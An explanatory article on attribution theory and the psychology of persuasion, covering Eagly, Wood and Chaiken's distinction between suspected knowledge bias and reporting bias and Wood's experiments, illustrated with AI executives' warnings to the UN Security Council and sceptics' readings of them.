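# Knowledge Bias, Reporting Bias and the Persuasiveness of Unexpected Positions

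## Why listeners ask what made a speaker say something

In the psychology of persuasion, knowledge bias and reporting bias are two faults that a listener may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias is a distorted view of the facts, and reporting bias is an unwillingness to report the facts as the speaker sees them. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, three American social psychologists, worked out the distinction in the 1970s to explain why a speaker who takes an unexpected position often persuades people better than one who takes the expected position. On their account, listeners look for the cause of a statement, and how readily they believe it depends on the cause they find.

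Two listeners can find different causes for the same words. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), both men asked governments to set safeguards for the technology their companies make, and also praised the good it could do.

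One listener concludes that it must be true. Companies do not normally run down their own products, and a carmaker that volunteers a fault in its brakes has probably found a fault in its brakes. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, came down on this side in the council chamber: "We cannot ignore them because they are right." (He gave the conclusion without the reasoning, and he may well have held it before he sat down.)

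Another listener concludes that an AI company's warning of doom must be an advertisement, because a machine that could end the world is very powerful, and power is what the company has to sell. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued along these lines at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he called the talk of doom "great PR" and a way to convince investors that a company's technology is strong. He added that companies use the fear to get regulators to block cheaper, freely available models. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) takes the same view of extinction warnings. The news site Zeteo published both sides on separate days, first an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who holds that the threat is real, and then *Big AI Wants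 You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), which argues that such predictions win press coverage and impress investors.

The believer and the sceptic have heard the same warning, and both know that the man who gave it runs an AI company. The believer sees his position as a reason to trust him and the sceptic sees it as a reason not to, because they disagree about what made him say it. People also disagree about whether such a warning helps or hurts the company.

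### How people explain behaviour

Psychologists call the study of such explanations attribution theory. It concerns the causes that ordinary people assign to their own and others' behavior, whether or not they are right. Its founding text is Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). Heider held that everyone is a "naive psychologist", meaning an untrained one, because people cannot see motives or abilities and so infer them from conduct. The textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* traces the idea to the way people describe geometric shapes moving on a screen in terms of causes and intentions, even though shapes have no intentions. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* puts Heider's point more strongly, claiming that people look for cause and effect everywhere, even where there is none.

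McArthur (1972) argues that knowing the causes of events makes the world more or less stable, predictable and controllable, and that what people expect from others and do to influence them depends on this knowledge. A shopkeeper who is curt by nature will be curt tomorrow, but one who is curt because his till has just broken may be pleasant in an hour. Half a century after Heider's book, the review *50 Years of Attribution Research* found massive support for his claim that nobody can explain human behaviour without taking this everyday psychology into account.

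People also assign praise or blame according to the cause they settle on. *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* describes a good deed as raising our opinion of the doer much more when we attribute it to the doer than to outside pressure. Listeners would therefore give a company little credit for a candid admission if they decided that its lawyers or investors had required it.

Harold Kelley, a social psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Heider's insight into something closer to a set of rules. He published the main parts from 1967 onwards, and *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) brought them together. Two of his rules matter for persuasion.

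The discounting principle holds that people give a possible cause less credit when another plausible cause is present. Suppose Ellen loses a tennis match to an opponent with an especially good serve. The serve seems to explain her loss. If we then learn that Ellen was still weak from the flu, the serve seems less decisive.

The augmentation principle covers the opposite case, in which people give a cause more credit because the effect occurred despite something working against it. Suppose Ellen had the flu and won. The flu made a win less likely, so whatever produced the win must have been strong enough to overcome it, and people will think better of her game than if she had won in full health.

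Both principles also apply to speech. When an actor praises a watch in an advertisement, the fee is enough to explain the praise, so viewers learn little about the watch. If the same actor tells an interviewer that the watch loses ten minutes a day, the fee cannot explain the criticism, because it was a reason to praise the watch. The most likely remaining explanation is that the criticism is true.

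### When people discount, and when they do not

The tennis match comes from an experiment that casts some doubt on Kelley's version of discounting, in which the mere presence of a second possible cause should make people less sure of the first. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1978) tested this with 165 people and 24 one-sentence descriptions of everyday events. In one, Susan gave 25 dollars to a cancer research fund. Some participants read one fact that might have contributed, such as that someone close to Susan had recently died of cancer. Others also read that Susan often gives money to charity. Participants then estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each fact had really contributed.

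Adding the extra fact made no systematic difference. The two groups' average estimates were within 0.01 of each other. But when participants learned that one of the facts had definitely contributed, they lowered their estimates for the other in 44 of 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average.

In a follow-up with 162 people, Shaklee and Fischhoff asked whether a cause had been present (was Ellen weak from the flu?) rather than whether it had contributed to the event. This time, knowing that the opponent had a good serve did lower the estimate for the flu, and the same pattern appeared in 37 of 48 comparisons. Shaklee and Fischhoff concluded that people follow a "principle of minimal causation", in which they look for one cause that is sufficient to explain the event and then dismiss the rest.

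None of these events was a statement by a speaker, so the finding may not carry over from Susan's donation to Amodei's speech. If it does, the common knowledge that AI companies need investors need not, by itself, make anyone discount a warning about AI. Discounting should start when a listener comes to believe that this need produced the warning, as Ng told his audience it did.

The finding also bears on how well the sceptic reasons. Susan may have given money both because of a death and because she is generous, since one cause does not rule out the other. Shaklee and Fischhoff argue that stopping at one sufficient cause is justified only if events have a particular causal structure, which the everyday events in their questionnaire probably lacked. In the same way, a company might issue a warning both because it impresses investors and because it is true. A listener who discovers the commercial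 motive has less reason to believe the warning but no new reason to think it false.

### Three possible causes of a stated position

In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis that Eagly supervised, Wood (1978) names three possible explanations for why a speaker makes a statement.

- The speaker's own characteristics. Wood's examples include a past affiliation, such as earlier work for an industry, and a trait such as extreme politeness.
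- The situation. The speaker may have had access to only part of the information, or may be facing an audience whose opinion he or she already knows.
- External reality, meaning the facts of the matter that the statement describes.

All three explanations could apply to what Amodei told the Security Council. He might have said AI was dangerous because he tends to see grave danger in any powerful technology. He might have said it because of the setting and the audience, which included diplomats in the room and investors, rivals and regulators outside it. Or AI might really be dangerous, and he might have said so because he had seen that it was.

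Amodei's statement is evidence about AI only if external reality led him to make it. If his outlook or his situation would have led him to say the same thing whatever the facts were, a listener can learn about Amodei from the statement but not about the danger. Similarly, a shop assistant who tells every customer that a coat looks good may be right about a particular customer, but that customer has learned nothing about whether the coat suits them. A listener therefore has to account for the speaker's characteristics and situation before taking the statement as a report on the world.

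A listener can rule out a chief executive's interests as the explanation for a speech if those interests would have led him to say something else, or if they fall well short of explaining what he did say. "Rule out" is a slightly strong term for this, because nobody can show that his interests played no part.

Wood connects the three causes to Kelley's two principles. Listeners usually know something about the speaker and the occasion, and they use it to predict the speaker's position. If the speaker takes the predicted position, the characteristic or pressure behind the prediction is a plausible cause, so listeners discount external reality as the cause. This is the discounting principle. If the speaker takes a different position despite that characteristic or pressure, listeners give external reality more credit, which is the augmentation principle. The believer assumes that a company's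 interest lies in calling its product safe, and so applies the augmentation principle to Amodei. The sceptic assumes that alarm is good for business, and so applies the discounting principle. Both apply the rule correctly, but they start from different predictions about what Amodei would say.

Wood saw a weakness in this scheme. The reasoning works by elimination, so it assumes that when neither the speaker's characteristics nor the situation can explain a statement, the only plausible cause left is a compelling reality. A listener who finds the position unacceptable may not accept that. Ng seems to be such a listener. He calls the claim that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous "because technology just doesn't work that way", which rules out external reality as a cause from the start. Some motive then has to explain the warning, and a commercial one is easy to find.

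Wood tested the worry on 288 women undergraduates. Each read an interview with a student who opposed her view on restricting pornography on campus, either moderately or strongly. The strength of the opposing position made no difference to how the readers explained it, which counts against the worry. But the readers rated the issue as neither important nor unimportant, so the result may not apply to a topic like extinction. Someone who thinks a claim about extinction is absurd is also further from it than a student who disagrees about a campus rule.

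The believer's reasoning by elimination also has a gap. Even if mentioning extinction makes AI harder to sell, that rules out only one situational cause. Others remain possible, including the wish for regulation that Ng describes, and so do causes in the speaker's own characteristics. Amodei could be wholly sincere and speaking against his company's interests, and could still be wrong because he sees the evidence through a conviction he formed long ago.

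### Expertise and trustworthiness

Before anyone applied attribution theory to persuasion, researchers usually divided a speaker's credibility into expertise, the ability to know the truth about a subject, and trustworthiness, the willingness to tell it. This division describes what listeners look for in a speaker, but not how they decide whether to trust a particular speaker on a given subject in front of a given audience.

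Few would deny that Amodei, as the head of an AI company, knows a good deal about AI, and his general reputation for honesty is the same for everyone who hears him on a given day. Yet the believer and the sceptic reach opposite judgements of how far to trust this one statement. The difference must come from how the position he took compares with what they expected of him.

In the earlier experiments that Wood surveyed, speakers who took positions at odds with their characteristics or situation were also generally more persuasive, and listeners generally rated them as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial. The choice of position raised even how expert a speaker seemed, although expertise sounds like a fixed attribute of a person. The effect did not appear in every experiment, and Wood complained that few of the researchers had measured what listeners expected the speaker to say, and few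 had asked listeners why they thought the speaker said it.

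## Two kinds of suspected bias and the experiment that separated them

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Eagly, Wood and Chaiken gave 355 undergraduates a speech by a small-town politician and asked how far his past, his audience and the facts had influenced his position. They also gave the students reason to suspect either that he had a mistaken view of the facts or that he would not say what he really thought. The most interesting results come from the cases in which he then said what a suspicious listener would expect.

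### Seeing wrongly and speaking falsely

Listeners suspect a knowledge bias when they doubt that the speaker understands the facts correctly, even if the speaker is speaking honestly. They suspect a reporting bias when they doubt that the speaker, even one who understands the facts well, is willing to give an accurate account. Both terms describe what listeners believe, and the speaker may have neither bias.

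Suppose a man tells a friend that his daughter plays the violin beautifully. He means it, but he loves her and has hardly heard another child play, so the friend suspects a knowledge bias, meaning that the father may be honestly mistaken. Later the girl's teacher says the same thing in front of the father. She has taught a hundred children and knows how good this one is, but the father pays for the lessons, so the friend suspects a reporting bias, meaning that the teacher may be hiding what she knows. The friend learns very little about the girl's playing from either of them.

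The teacher might admit that the girl should try the piano if the friend asked her in private. Asking the father in private wouldn't help, because he would say the same thing even to a stranger. It also wouldn't help with a teacher who was too polite to criticise any child to anyone.

As that polite teacher shows, either bias can come from the speaker's characteristics or from the situation. Of the causes that Wood lists, a past affiliation or limited information leads listeners to suspect a knowledge bias, while extreme politeness or an audience's known opinion leads them to suspect a reporting bias. Values can also make listeners suspect a knowledge bias, since someone with strong commitments may notice mainly the evidence that supports those commitments.

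Listeners must also expect a speaker to take a particular position before he can defy their suspicion. If they know that a lawyer used to have ties to industry, they can predict that he will take industry's side, and he can then confirm or disconfirm that prediction. If they merely think he is a fool or a liar, they are suspicious but have no expectancy about his position, so he can't win them over by surprising them.

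The two kinds of suspicion need to be tested with different evidence. Ng, who thinks that AI companies talk of doom for effect, suspects a reporting bias. Another sceptic, who thinks that Amodei sincerely sees danger where there is none, suspects a knowledge bias. Private notes in which Amodei gave his staff the same warning would count against Ng's suspicion, but not against the other sceptic's, which already assumes that Amodei is sincere.

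### Two earlier experiments

In *Effect on Opinion Change of How Desirable the Communication Is*, Mills and Jellison (1967) had already reported that a speech persuaded people more when they believed the speaker had given it to an audience that would not welcome it. Listeners who cannot attribute a speech to a wish to please have less reason to suspect a reporting bias.

In *An Attribution Analysis of the Effect of Communicator Characteristics on Opinion Change*, Eagly and Chaiken (1975) reasoned that listeners expect attractive people to take agreeable positions, so an attractive speaker with an unwelcome message should be unusually persuasive. They tested this with messages about the future incidence of venereal disease and the job market awaiting undergraduates, topics on which their listeners might well have preferred good news. The results supported the prediction. According to Wood,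 listeners also remembered the most arguments when the speaker took a position they had not expected.

Wood classes the suspicion about attractive speakers as a knowledge bias. The idea is presumably that attractive people have had pleasant lives and so come to see the world as pleasant.

Each of these experiments dealt with one source of suspicion, so neither could show whether the kind of suspicion matters. It should matter if listeners look for the cause of a statement. They should then think differently of a speaker they consider deluded than of one they consider pandering, even if they ignore what both say. If listeners are simply impressed by surprises and bored by expected statements, there is no reason for the two cases to differ.

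### The lawyer and the river

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken invented a small town in the American West with a pollution problem. The town's main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. It could make major changes at once, which might get it into financial trouble, or gradual ones, which might permanently ruin the local river. The researchers called the first option pro-environment and the second pro-business, and they described the dispute so that students would start out neutral. A student who already cared about the river would have had her own reasons to accept or reject a speech about it.

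The speaker was a lawyer running for mayor, so he could have past ties to one side of a dispute and also need votes. His ties were the reason to suspect a knowledge bias, and the audience he was addressing was the reason to suspect a reporting bias. In every version he argued for the pro-environment position.

| What students learned about the lawyer | Bias they had reason to suspect | Position they had reason to expect | Effect of the pro-environment speech |
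|---|---|---|---|
| He had ties to industrial interests | Knowledge bias | Pro-business | Disconfirmed the expectancy |
| He had ties to environmental interests | Knowledge bias | Pro-environment | Confirmed the expectancy |
| He was addressing company workers | Reporting bias | Pro-business | Disconfirmed the expectancy |
| He was addressing environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism | Reporting bias | Pro-environment | Confirmed the expectancy |

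The lawyer always took the same side, so the students' feelings about that side cannot explain why some found him more convincing than others did. The researchers measured the students' opinions on the dispute and their impressions of the lawyer, including how biased, sincere and manipulative he seemed. They also asked the students how important various influences had been in leading him to his position.

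With both kinds of suspected bias, the lawyer was more persuasive and seemed less biased when he took a position his listeners didn't expect. A speech in favor of protecting the river was more persuasive if he had industrial ties than if he had environmental ties, and more persuasive if he gave it to company workers than to environmentalists.

The students' explanations also mostly fitted the theory. As Kelley's discounting principle requires, they thought that the speaker's background had been an important influence when he said what his background predicted, and that the audience's opinion had been important when he said what the audience wanted to hear.

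But one result leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the theory. If an unexpected speaker persuades people because they decide that the facts must have convinced him, the students should have rated the facts as a more important influence when he surprised them. Wood reports that their ratings of the importance of "facts" were no different whether he confirmed or disconfirmed the expectancy.

In her later experiment on pornography, Wood asked about "factual evidence" instead of "facts", and this time readers did rate it as more important when the speaker surprised them. She attributed the difference to the wording. She may be right, because both sides of a dispute have facts, while "evidence" suggests something that might settle it. However, she had also changed the topic, the speaker and the participants. The 1978 experiment by itself is good evidence that listeners attribute a speaker's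 position to bias when they can see one, but it doesn't directly show that they otherwise attribute the position to the facts.

### What the lawyer's speech leaves open

The lawyer never argued for the company, so his past made his position surprising to the students only when he had ties to industry. The students may have thought those ties meant he knew more about what the clean-up would cost. If so, his apparent expertise would explain some of his persuasiveness, and a former environmentalist arguing for the company might have been less persuasive.

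The students were also judging a speech made to other people, so their opinions don't show what the company workers would have thought. A worker who feared for his job might have disliked the speech intensely, however brave it seemed to a student reading about it. A candidate who wanted only the workers' votes might have done better to flatter them. Mills and Jellison's result has the same limit, since an unwelcome speech can earn a speaker credit with onlookers but lose him the support of his audience.

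The students also had no stake in the town, because it did not exist. They knew so little about the lawyer that a single fact about his past or his audience could easily dominate their view of him. Outside an experiment, people may not know a speaker's past, or may know too much about him to form a clear prediction. Wood worried that her own participants may have tried to weigh messages objectively because they were supplying information for an experiment, and that people may rely more on their existing opinions in ordinary life. The same concern applies here.

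Comparing speakers who confirm expectancies with speakers who disconfirm them cannot show whether surprise helps a speaker or predictability hurts him, because either would produce a difference. Koeske and Crano (1968), in *The Effect of Congruous and Incongruous Source-Statement Combinations*, compared a predictable speaker with one about whom listeners had no expectancy. According to Wood, the predictable speaker was slightly less credible but just as persuasive.

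### Sincere and still discounted

The two kinds of suspicion affected the students' view of the lawyer's character differently. They thought him insincere and manipulative when he gave environmentalists and the tourist trade the speech they wanted, but sincere when he said what a man with his past would be likely to say. In the second case they still thought him biased, and he was less persuasive than when his past suggested he would take the opposite position.

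This makes sense if listeners ask where the speaker went wrong. A candidate who panders may or may not believe what he says, so listeners can't infer much about his opinions from his speech. A candidate with a one-sided past says what he thinks, but his opinions about the river are unreliable. Listeners learn little about the river from either speech, but only the candidate who panders has been dishonest.

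When the students suspected the lawyer of a knowledge bias, they rated him as more biased but no less sincere. This is hard to explain if listeners form a single overall impression of a speaker and accept or reject what he says accordingly, because a bad impression should have lowered both ratings.

Wood found the same separation when she tested knowledge bias by itself. Her speaker was Jim H., a student who gave two interviews three weeks apart. In the first, he was either strongly for or strongly against unlimited freedom of speech. The Jim who was for it belonged to a Unitarian church, supported abortion and had written about free speech for a journalism course. The Jim who was against it was a Catholic who opposed abortion and had written about free speech for a religious studies course. In the second interview, a graduate student asked him about restricting pornography on campus. Wood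 told her readers that the interviewees did not know the interviews were connected, so Jim had no obvious reason to make his answers match.

Wood first checked that readers would be surprised if Jim's position on pornography did not fit his views on free speech. She asked 79 other students, who had not seen his answer on pornography, how likely he was to take various positions on it. On a 15-point scale, they rated the positions that fitted his views on free speech at about 12 on average and those that did not at about 4. They also had similar opinions of both versions of Jim, though they tended slightly to see the supporter of free speech as more open-minded. This makes it unlikely that readers later preferred one version simply because they had liked him better from the start.

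Because Jim always opposed his reader's view, he argued for restrictions with some readers and against them with others. One version cited Scandinavian census data showing that sex crimes had fallen since pornography became legal, and the other cited the same kind of data showing that they had risen. Wood could therefore test the effect of surprise on both sides of an issue, which was not possible with the speech about the river. The side Jim took made no difference to how much readers changed their opinions. This partly answers the worry that only a man with industrial ties benefits from taking an unexpected position, at least when the audience suspects a knowledge bias.

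Wood's readers rated Jim on ten qualities, most of which fell into three groups: honesty and sincerity, open-mindedness and lack of bias, and opportunism and manipulation. Jim seemed more biased when he said what readers expected, but no less sincere and no more manipulative. Readers also rated him as more consistent in that case, but this doesn't seem to have helped him.

They did not take the unpredictable Jim's words entirely at face value either. When Wood asked them to estimate his private opinion, they placed it nearer the middle of the scale than that of a Jim who had said what they expected. They seem to have combined what he said with what they knew about him. A listener can believe that something real must have moved a Jim who values free speech to support restrictions, and still think he may have mixed feelings.

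The effect on readers' own opinions was much less certain. Wood says that she replicated the 1978 finding, with the unpredictable speaker more persuasive, but the overall difference between her conditions met the usual standard of statistical significance only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only if it lies in the predicted direction. At one point she also reports that the predictable Jim was more persuasive. This is almost certainly a slip, since the one-tailed test and her whole discussion make sense only if the unpredictable speaker was more persuasive.

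Some readers in Wood's experiment knew nothing about Jim's views on free speech. Jim was not reliably more or less persuasive to them than to readers who found his position predictable or surprising, so the experiment does not settle whether surprise increases persuasiveness or predictability reduces it. The explanations that readers gave suggest that surprise increases it. Compared with readers who knew nothing about his views, those whom Jim surprised gave factual evidence more credit, and those who found him predictable gave it no less.

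Wood did not test a reporting bias but assumed that it would produce similar results. That assumption is reasonable for persuasion but not for sincerity, since the students had found the pandering lawyer insincere. The claim that listeners see a speaker as insincere when he confirms a suspected reporting bias therefore depends much more on the 1978 experiment than does the claim that they can find a speaker both sincere and biased.

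Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) returned to this second claim in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*. They treat bias and untrustworthiness as separate perceptions and hold that bias has its own effects on credibility and persuasion. They suggest that research on perceived bias was sparse partly because some earlier researchers had confused it with untrustworthiness. Their terms differ from those of 1978, when knowledge bias and reporting bias both counted as biases. Bias in an honest speaker, as they use the term, is close to knowledge bias, while reporting bias is closer to what they call untrustworthiness.

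A summary can easily blur the distinction between knowledge bias and reporting bias. Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe the attributional account in terms of self-interest: people expect speakers to take positions that serve their own interests, and when a speaker does not, they see the speaker as more trustworthy and the message as more valid. But self-interest is only one good reason to expect a position. A lawyer with past ties to environmentalists may gain nothing from a clean river, and Jim had nothing obvious to gain from his answer about pornography. An unexpected position also doesn't always increase trust. Wood's readers thought Jim was less biased when he surprised them, but they had never doubted his sincerity and did not rate it any higher.

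Listeners can also suspect a speaker of both biases at once, and the same speech can defy one suspicion while confirming the other. Suppose the lawyer with industrial ties had argued for protecting the river in front of the environmentalists. A listener who knew about his past would be surprised and might conclude that the evidence had changed his mind, while one who considered the audience would expect the speech and might conclude that he was trying to please it. If he then gave the same speech to the company workers, a wish to please the audience would no longer explain it. But that would show only that he was willing to say it to them, and whether he was right would still depend on how well he understood the river.

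## From an inferred cause to a changed opinion

A listener who has worked out why a speaker took a position may still disagree with it. A student could decide that only the facts would have made a lawyer with industrial ties argue for protecting the river, and still think that the company should take its time over the clean-up. In the thesis that contains the experiment on Jim and pornography, Wood proposed steps by which explaining a speaker's position leads listeners to change their own, and she tried to measure each step.

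### The proposed steps

In Wood's model, a listener uses what she knows about the speaker to predict his position before the message and to explain it afterward.

Next she judges whether Jim is biased. He seems biased if she thinks he spoke from his commitments rather than from the evidence. Finally she adjusts her own opinion, moving further toward Jim's position if he seems unbiased.

In Wood's model, the inferred cause should affect opinion only through the judgement of bias. A reader might decide that figures on sex crimes led Jim to his position, but also think that he believes any figure that suits his mood. According to the model, attributing his position to the evidence should do little to persuade her, because she still thinks he is biased.

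The arguments can also change a reader's opinion on their own. A reader who remembers that sex crimes fell in Scandinavia may change her mind for that reason, whatever she thinks of Jim. Wood also expected readers' judgements of bias to affect how much they remembered, because a reader who has already decided whether to trust Jim has less reason to study his arguments.

### A strong inference and a weak change of opinion

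Wood recruited 487 women who were studying psychology. She excluded 120 who were neutral about restricting pornography, since Jim could not argue against an opinion they did not have. Of the rest, 288 read Jim's answer and 79 only predicted it. About a third of the readers knew nothing about his views on free speech and served as the control group.

Readers strongly expected Jim to take a position that fitted his views, giving such positions an average likelihood rating of 12.04, compared with 4.1 for positions that did not fit. Readers who found his answer predictable also attributed it much more strongly to his views on free speech than readers who found it surprising did. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

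Their own opinions moved much less. Wood used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and found F(2, 276) = 2.57. If Jim's background had no effect on anyone's opinion, three groups of this size would still differ by at least that much about 8 times in 100, and psychologists usually want fewer than 5.

Wood got below 5 in 100 by using a one-tailed test, arguing that earlier research had shown which way the difference should go. A one-tailed test is easier to justify for two groups, where the difference can go only two ways, than for three, which can fall in six orders. Her comparison of just the two groups who knew Jim's views is easier to interpret, and chance would produce a difference of that size about 3 times in 100. But this is the comparison she reports backwards, with the predictable Jim ahead, so the figure supports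 her theory only if the mistake is in the wording.

Neither of these groups differed reliably from the control group, which was also a slightly awkward baseline. About two dozen readers guessed that Wood was testing whether Jim could persuade them, and 13 of them were in the control group. She kept them all in the analysis, partly because earlier research had found no clear relation between such suspicions and opinion change.

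Even if the effect on opinion was real, it was small. The share of the variance in opinion change (a measure of how much readers differed in how far they moved) that Jim's background explains follows from Wood's result:

(2 × 2.57) ÷ (2 × 2.57 + 276) ≈ 0.018

That is a little under 2 per cent, so knowing whether Jim had surprised a reader would hardly help anyone guess how much her opinion had changed.

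The general idea has nonetheless become textbook material. A psychology textbook from Lumen Learning cites the experiment with the lawyer and a 1981 article by Wood and Eagly for the claim that people who seem to argue in their own interest may be ineffective. One of its examples is an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case. If Jim's readers are a guide, the payment would affect jurors' opinion of the witness much more clearly than their opinion of the case.

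### Where the effect gets lost

Wood used path analysis to estimate a coefficient for each link between one step in her sequence and the next. If the coefficient is 0.40, readers who are one standard deviation above average on the first measure will, other things being equal, be 0.40 of a standard deviation above average on the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread around the average.) She estimated the links separately for the readers whom Jim surprised, the readers who found him predictable and the control group, with about 96 readers in each.

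Among the readers whom Jim surprised, those who attributed his position more to factual evidence also saw him as less biased (coefficient .24). Opinion change was greater among those who saw him as less biased (.40) and among those who remembered more of his arguments (.32). Recall and perceived lack of bias together explained 21 per cent of the variance in opinion change.

Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the effect of its first variable on its last through that path. By Wood's figures, a reader who gave factual evidence one standard deviation more credit than average would have moved only about a tenth of a standard deviation further toward Jim's position (.24 × .40 ≈ .10).

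Recall reduced this a little more. Among the same readers, those who saw Jim as less biased remembered fewer of his arguments (a coefficient of −.21), and those who remembered fewer arguments changed their opinions less (.32). The product of these coefficients is about −.07, which lowers the total effect of judged lack of bias from .40 to .33. The tenth of a standard deviation then falls to about .08.

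| What readers knew about Jim | Variance in judged bias that readers' explanations account for | Link between judged lack of bias and recall | Variance in opinion change that judged bias and recall account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views that made his answer surprising | 10% | −.21 | 21% |
| Views that made his answer predictable | 14% | −.10 (not significant) | 10% |
| Nothing about his views | No significant link | .02 (not significant) | 13% |

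We would expect these losses if each judgement has many causes. Readers' explanations of Jim's position accounted for at most 14 per cent of the variance in judged bias. Much of the rest may have come from how he argued. In every version he gave three arguments for his position and one against it, so he may have seemed fairly even-handed even when his position was predictable. Readers had also formed their opinions on pornography before they heard of him, presumably for reasons unrelated to him. And since Wood measured opinion change by comparing two answers, carelessness in either would have made the measurement less reliable.

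Amodei's listeners could stop at any of the same points. One might decide that his warning to the Security Council was not salesmanship but still think he is prone to alarm. Another might also think him level-headed but have her own reasons for believing AI is harmless. Both would have drawn the inference the theory predicts, but a poll that asked them only about AI would not detect it.

### Fewer arguments remembered

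Readers surprised by Jim remembered fewer of his arguments than the control group did. They also remembered fewer than readers who found him predictable, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So Jim seems to have been more persuasive when he was surprising than when he was predictable, even though readers took in less of what he said.

Wood explained this as a mental shortcut, drawing on Chaiken's then-unpublished work on how much effort listeners put into a message. Chaiken (1980) contrasts a systematic view of persuasion, in which listeners work through a message's arguments, with a heuristic view, in which they make little effort and rely on more accessible information, such as who the speaker is. Wood's readers had little reason to make an effort, because the issue was only moderately important to them (8.86 on a 15-point scale) and nothing depended on what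 they decided.

A reader in this frame of mind wants to know whether she can trust Jim. If he takes a position she didn't expect, she can conclude that the evidence persuaded him and accept his position without much study. A predictable position doesn't tell her whether to trust him, so she pays more attention to what he says. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) similarly describes listeners who already trust a speaker as having little need to examine the message closely.

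However, Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite three years earlier, when listeners remembered the most arguments from a speaker who surprised them. Wood suggested that venereal disease and the job market mattered more to students than pornography did. On this explanation, students attended to both the speaker and the arguments because they would have to think about those topics again. A speaker who seemed unbiased may then have made the arguments seem more worth remembering. This is plausible, but Wood did not vary the importance of the topic within one experiment. The two experiments also used speakers who were surprising for different reasons, as one was attractive and the other had strong views on free speech.

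Wood's own data also support the short cut less than she suggests. She concluded that judgements of bias affected recall only when Jim surprised his readers, because the link was significant in that group and in neither of the others. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. The coefficients were −.21 for the surprising Jim and −.10 for the predictable one, and with about 96 readers in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

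Recall is an imperfect measure of attention. Wood asked readers to write down Jim's arguments after they finished reading. A reader might have thought hard about the crime figures, found them convincing, and then remembered only that Jim seemed to be right.

### What the coefficients cannot prove

Wood controlled which version of Jim each reader read about. If she assigned the versions at random, the differences between the groups show what his background caused. But she only measured the steps between his background and readers' new opinions. Readers reported their explanations, judgements of bias and new opinions in the same questionnaire, after reading his answer. When Wood writes that readers' explanations were "causally related" to their judgements of bias, she claims more than these ratings can support.

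The order of the steps comes from Wood's theory. Suppose the Scandinavian figures persuade a reader who has given no thought to Jim's motives. Because she now agrees with him, she thinks better of him and rates him as unbiased. When she is asked on the questionnaire what led him to his position, she gives the evidence a high rating because it led her to the same position. Her answers could be identical to those of a reader who went through Wood's steps in order.

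More careful arithmetic would not distinguish these two readers. Leaving recall aside, the inferred cause may affect the judgement of bias, which then affects opinion. In that case, the correlation between inferred cause and opinion should equal the correlation between inferred cause and judged bias multiplied by the correlation between judged bias and opinion. The same is true if opinion affects the judgement of bias, which then affects the inferred cause. A generous temperament could also produce the pattern without any of the three affecting another, if generous readers think well of Jim, credit him with good reasons and are more easily persuaded.

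Another problem is that Wood estimated the paths separately for readers who found Jim surprising, readers who found him predictable and readers to whom he was unknown. The coefficients of .40 and .32 therefore help explain why some surprised readers moved further than others, but not why surprised readers moved further than readers who found Jim predictable, which is the effect the theory is about.

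A more direct test would have been to pool the groups and check whether Jim's background still affected opinion among readers who judged him equally biased. If it did not, perceived bias would be a good candidate for the step through which his background affected opinion. Wood concluded that Jim's background affected opinion mainly through her proposed steps, and pointed out that its effects were largest on the inferences, smaller on perceived bias and smallest on opinion. Her theory predicts this pattern, but so would many others, because opinions are generally harder to shift than impressions of a stranger.

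She also dropped the nonsignificant links and recalculated the rest from the same readers' answers. This makes a model look neater than it is likely to look with new readers, because some of the links she kept will have been significant by chance.

To show that the inferred cause matters, an experimenter would have to change it directly. She could tell every reader that Jim believes in free speech but supports restrictions, and tell half of them that he had also recently made friends with people campaigning for restrictions. His position would clash with his known views for all the readers, but those told about his friends would have an explanation that did not involve the evidence. If they found him no more persuasive than a Jim who took the predictable position, this would be good evidence that the inference changes opinions. If they found him just as persuasive as the other half did, the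 clash itself would be a better explanation for his persuasiveness.

### Moderate and extreme positions

Wood's worry about positions that listeners find unacceptable fits social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland published in 1961. In this theory, people compare a message with their own opinion. They shift toward a position close to their own, which falls within their "latitude of acceptance", but shift little or not at all toward a distant one, which falls within their "latitude of rejection". If Wood was right, surprise should make Jim more persuasive when he takes a moderate position but do little for him when he takes an extreme one.

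The moderate Jim said that there were good reasons on both sides and that he guessed pornography "possibly" should (or should not) be allowed on campus. The extreme Jim took a definite position. Readers noticed the difference and thought the extreme Jim less objective, but the extremity of his position affected neither how far their own opinions moved nor the benefit of surprise.

Wood considered two reasons for this, apart from the possibility that her participants were trying to be objective. First, people's explanations may not depend on whether they agree with the speaker. Second, the extreme Jim may not have been extreme enough. According to social judgment theory, people who care little about an issue find few positions objectionable, so even a definite opinion on pornography may have fallen outside the participants' latitude of rejection.

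Her figures also suggest that the moderate Jim may not have been very moderate. She measured opinions on a scale from 1 (for restrictions) to 15 (against them). Readers who favoured restrictions started at 4.12 on average, and they placed the moderate Jim at 11.02 and the extreme Jim at 13.93. Readers who opposed restrictions started at 12.33, and they placed the moderate Jim at 4.93 and the extreme Jim at 1.81. The moderate Jim was therefore about 7 points away from his readers and the extreme Jim about 10, on a scale that spans 14. Wood had compared a large disagreement with a larger one, and had not tested a small one.

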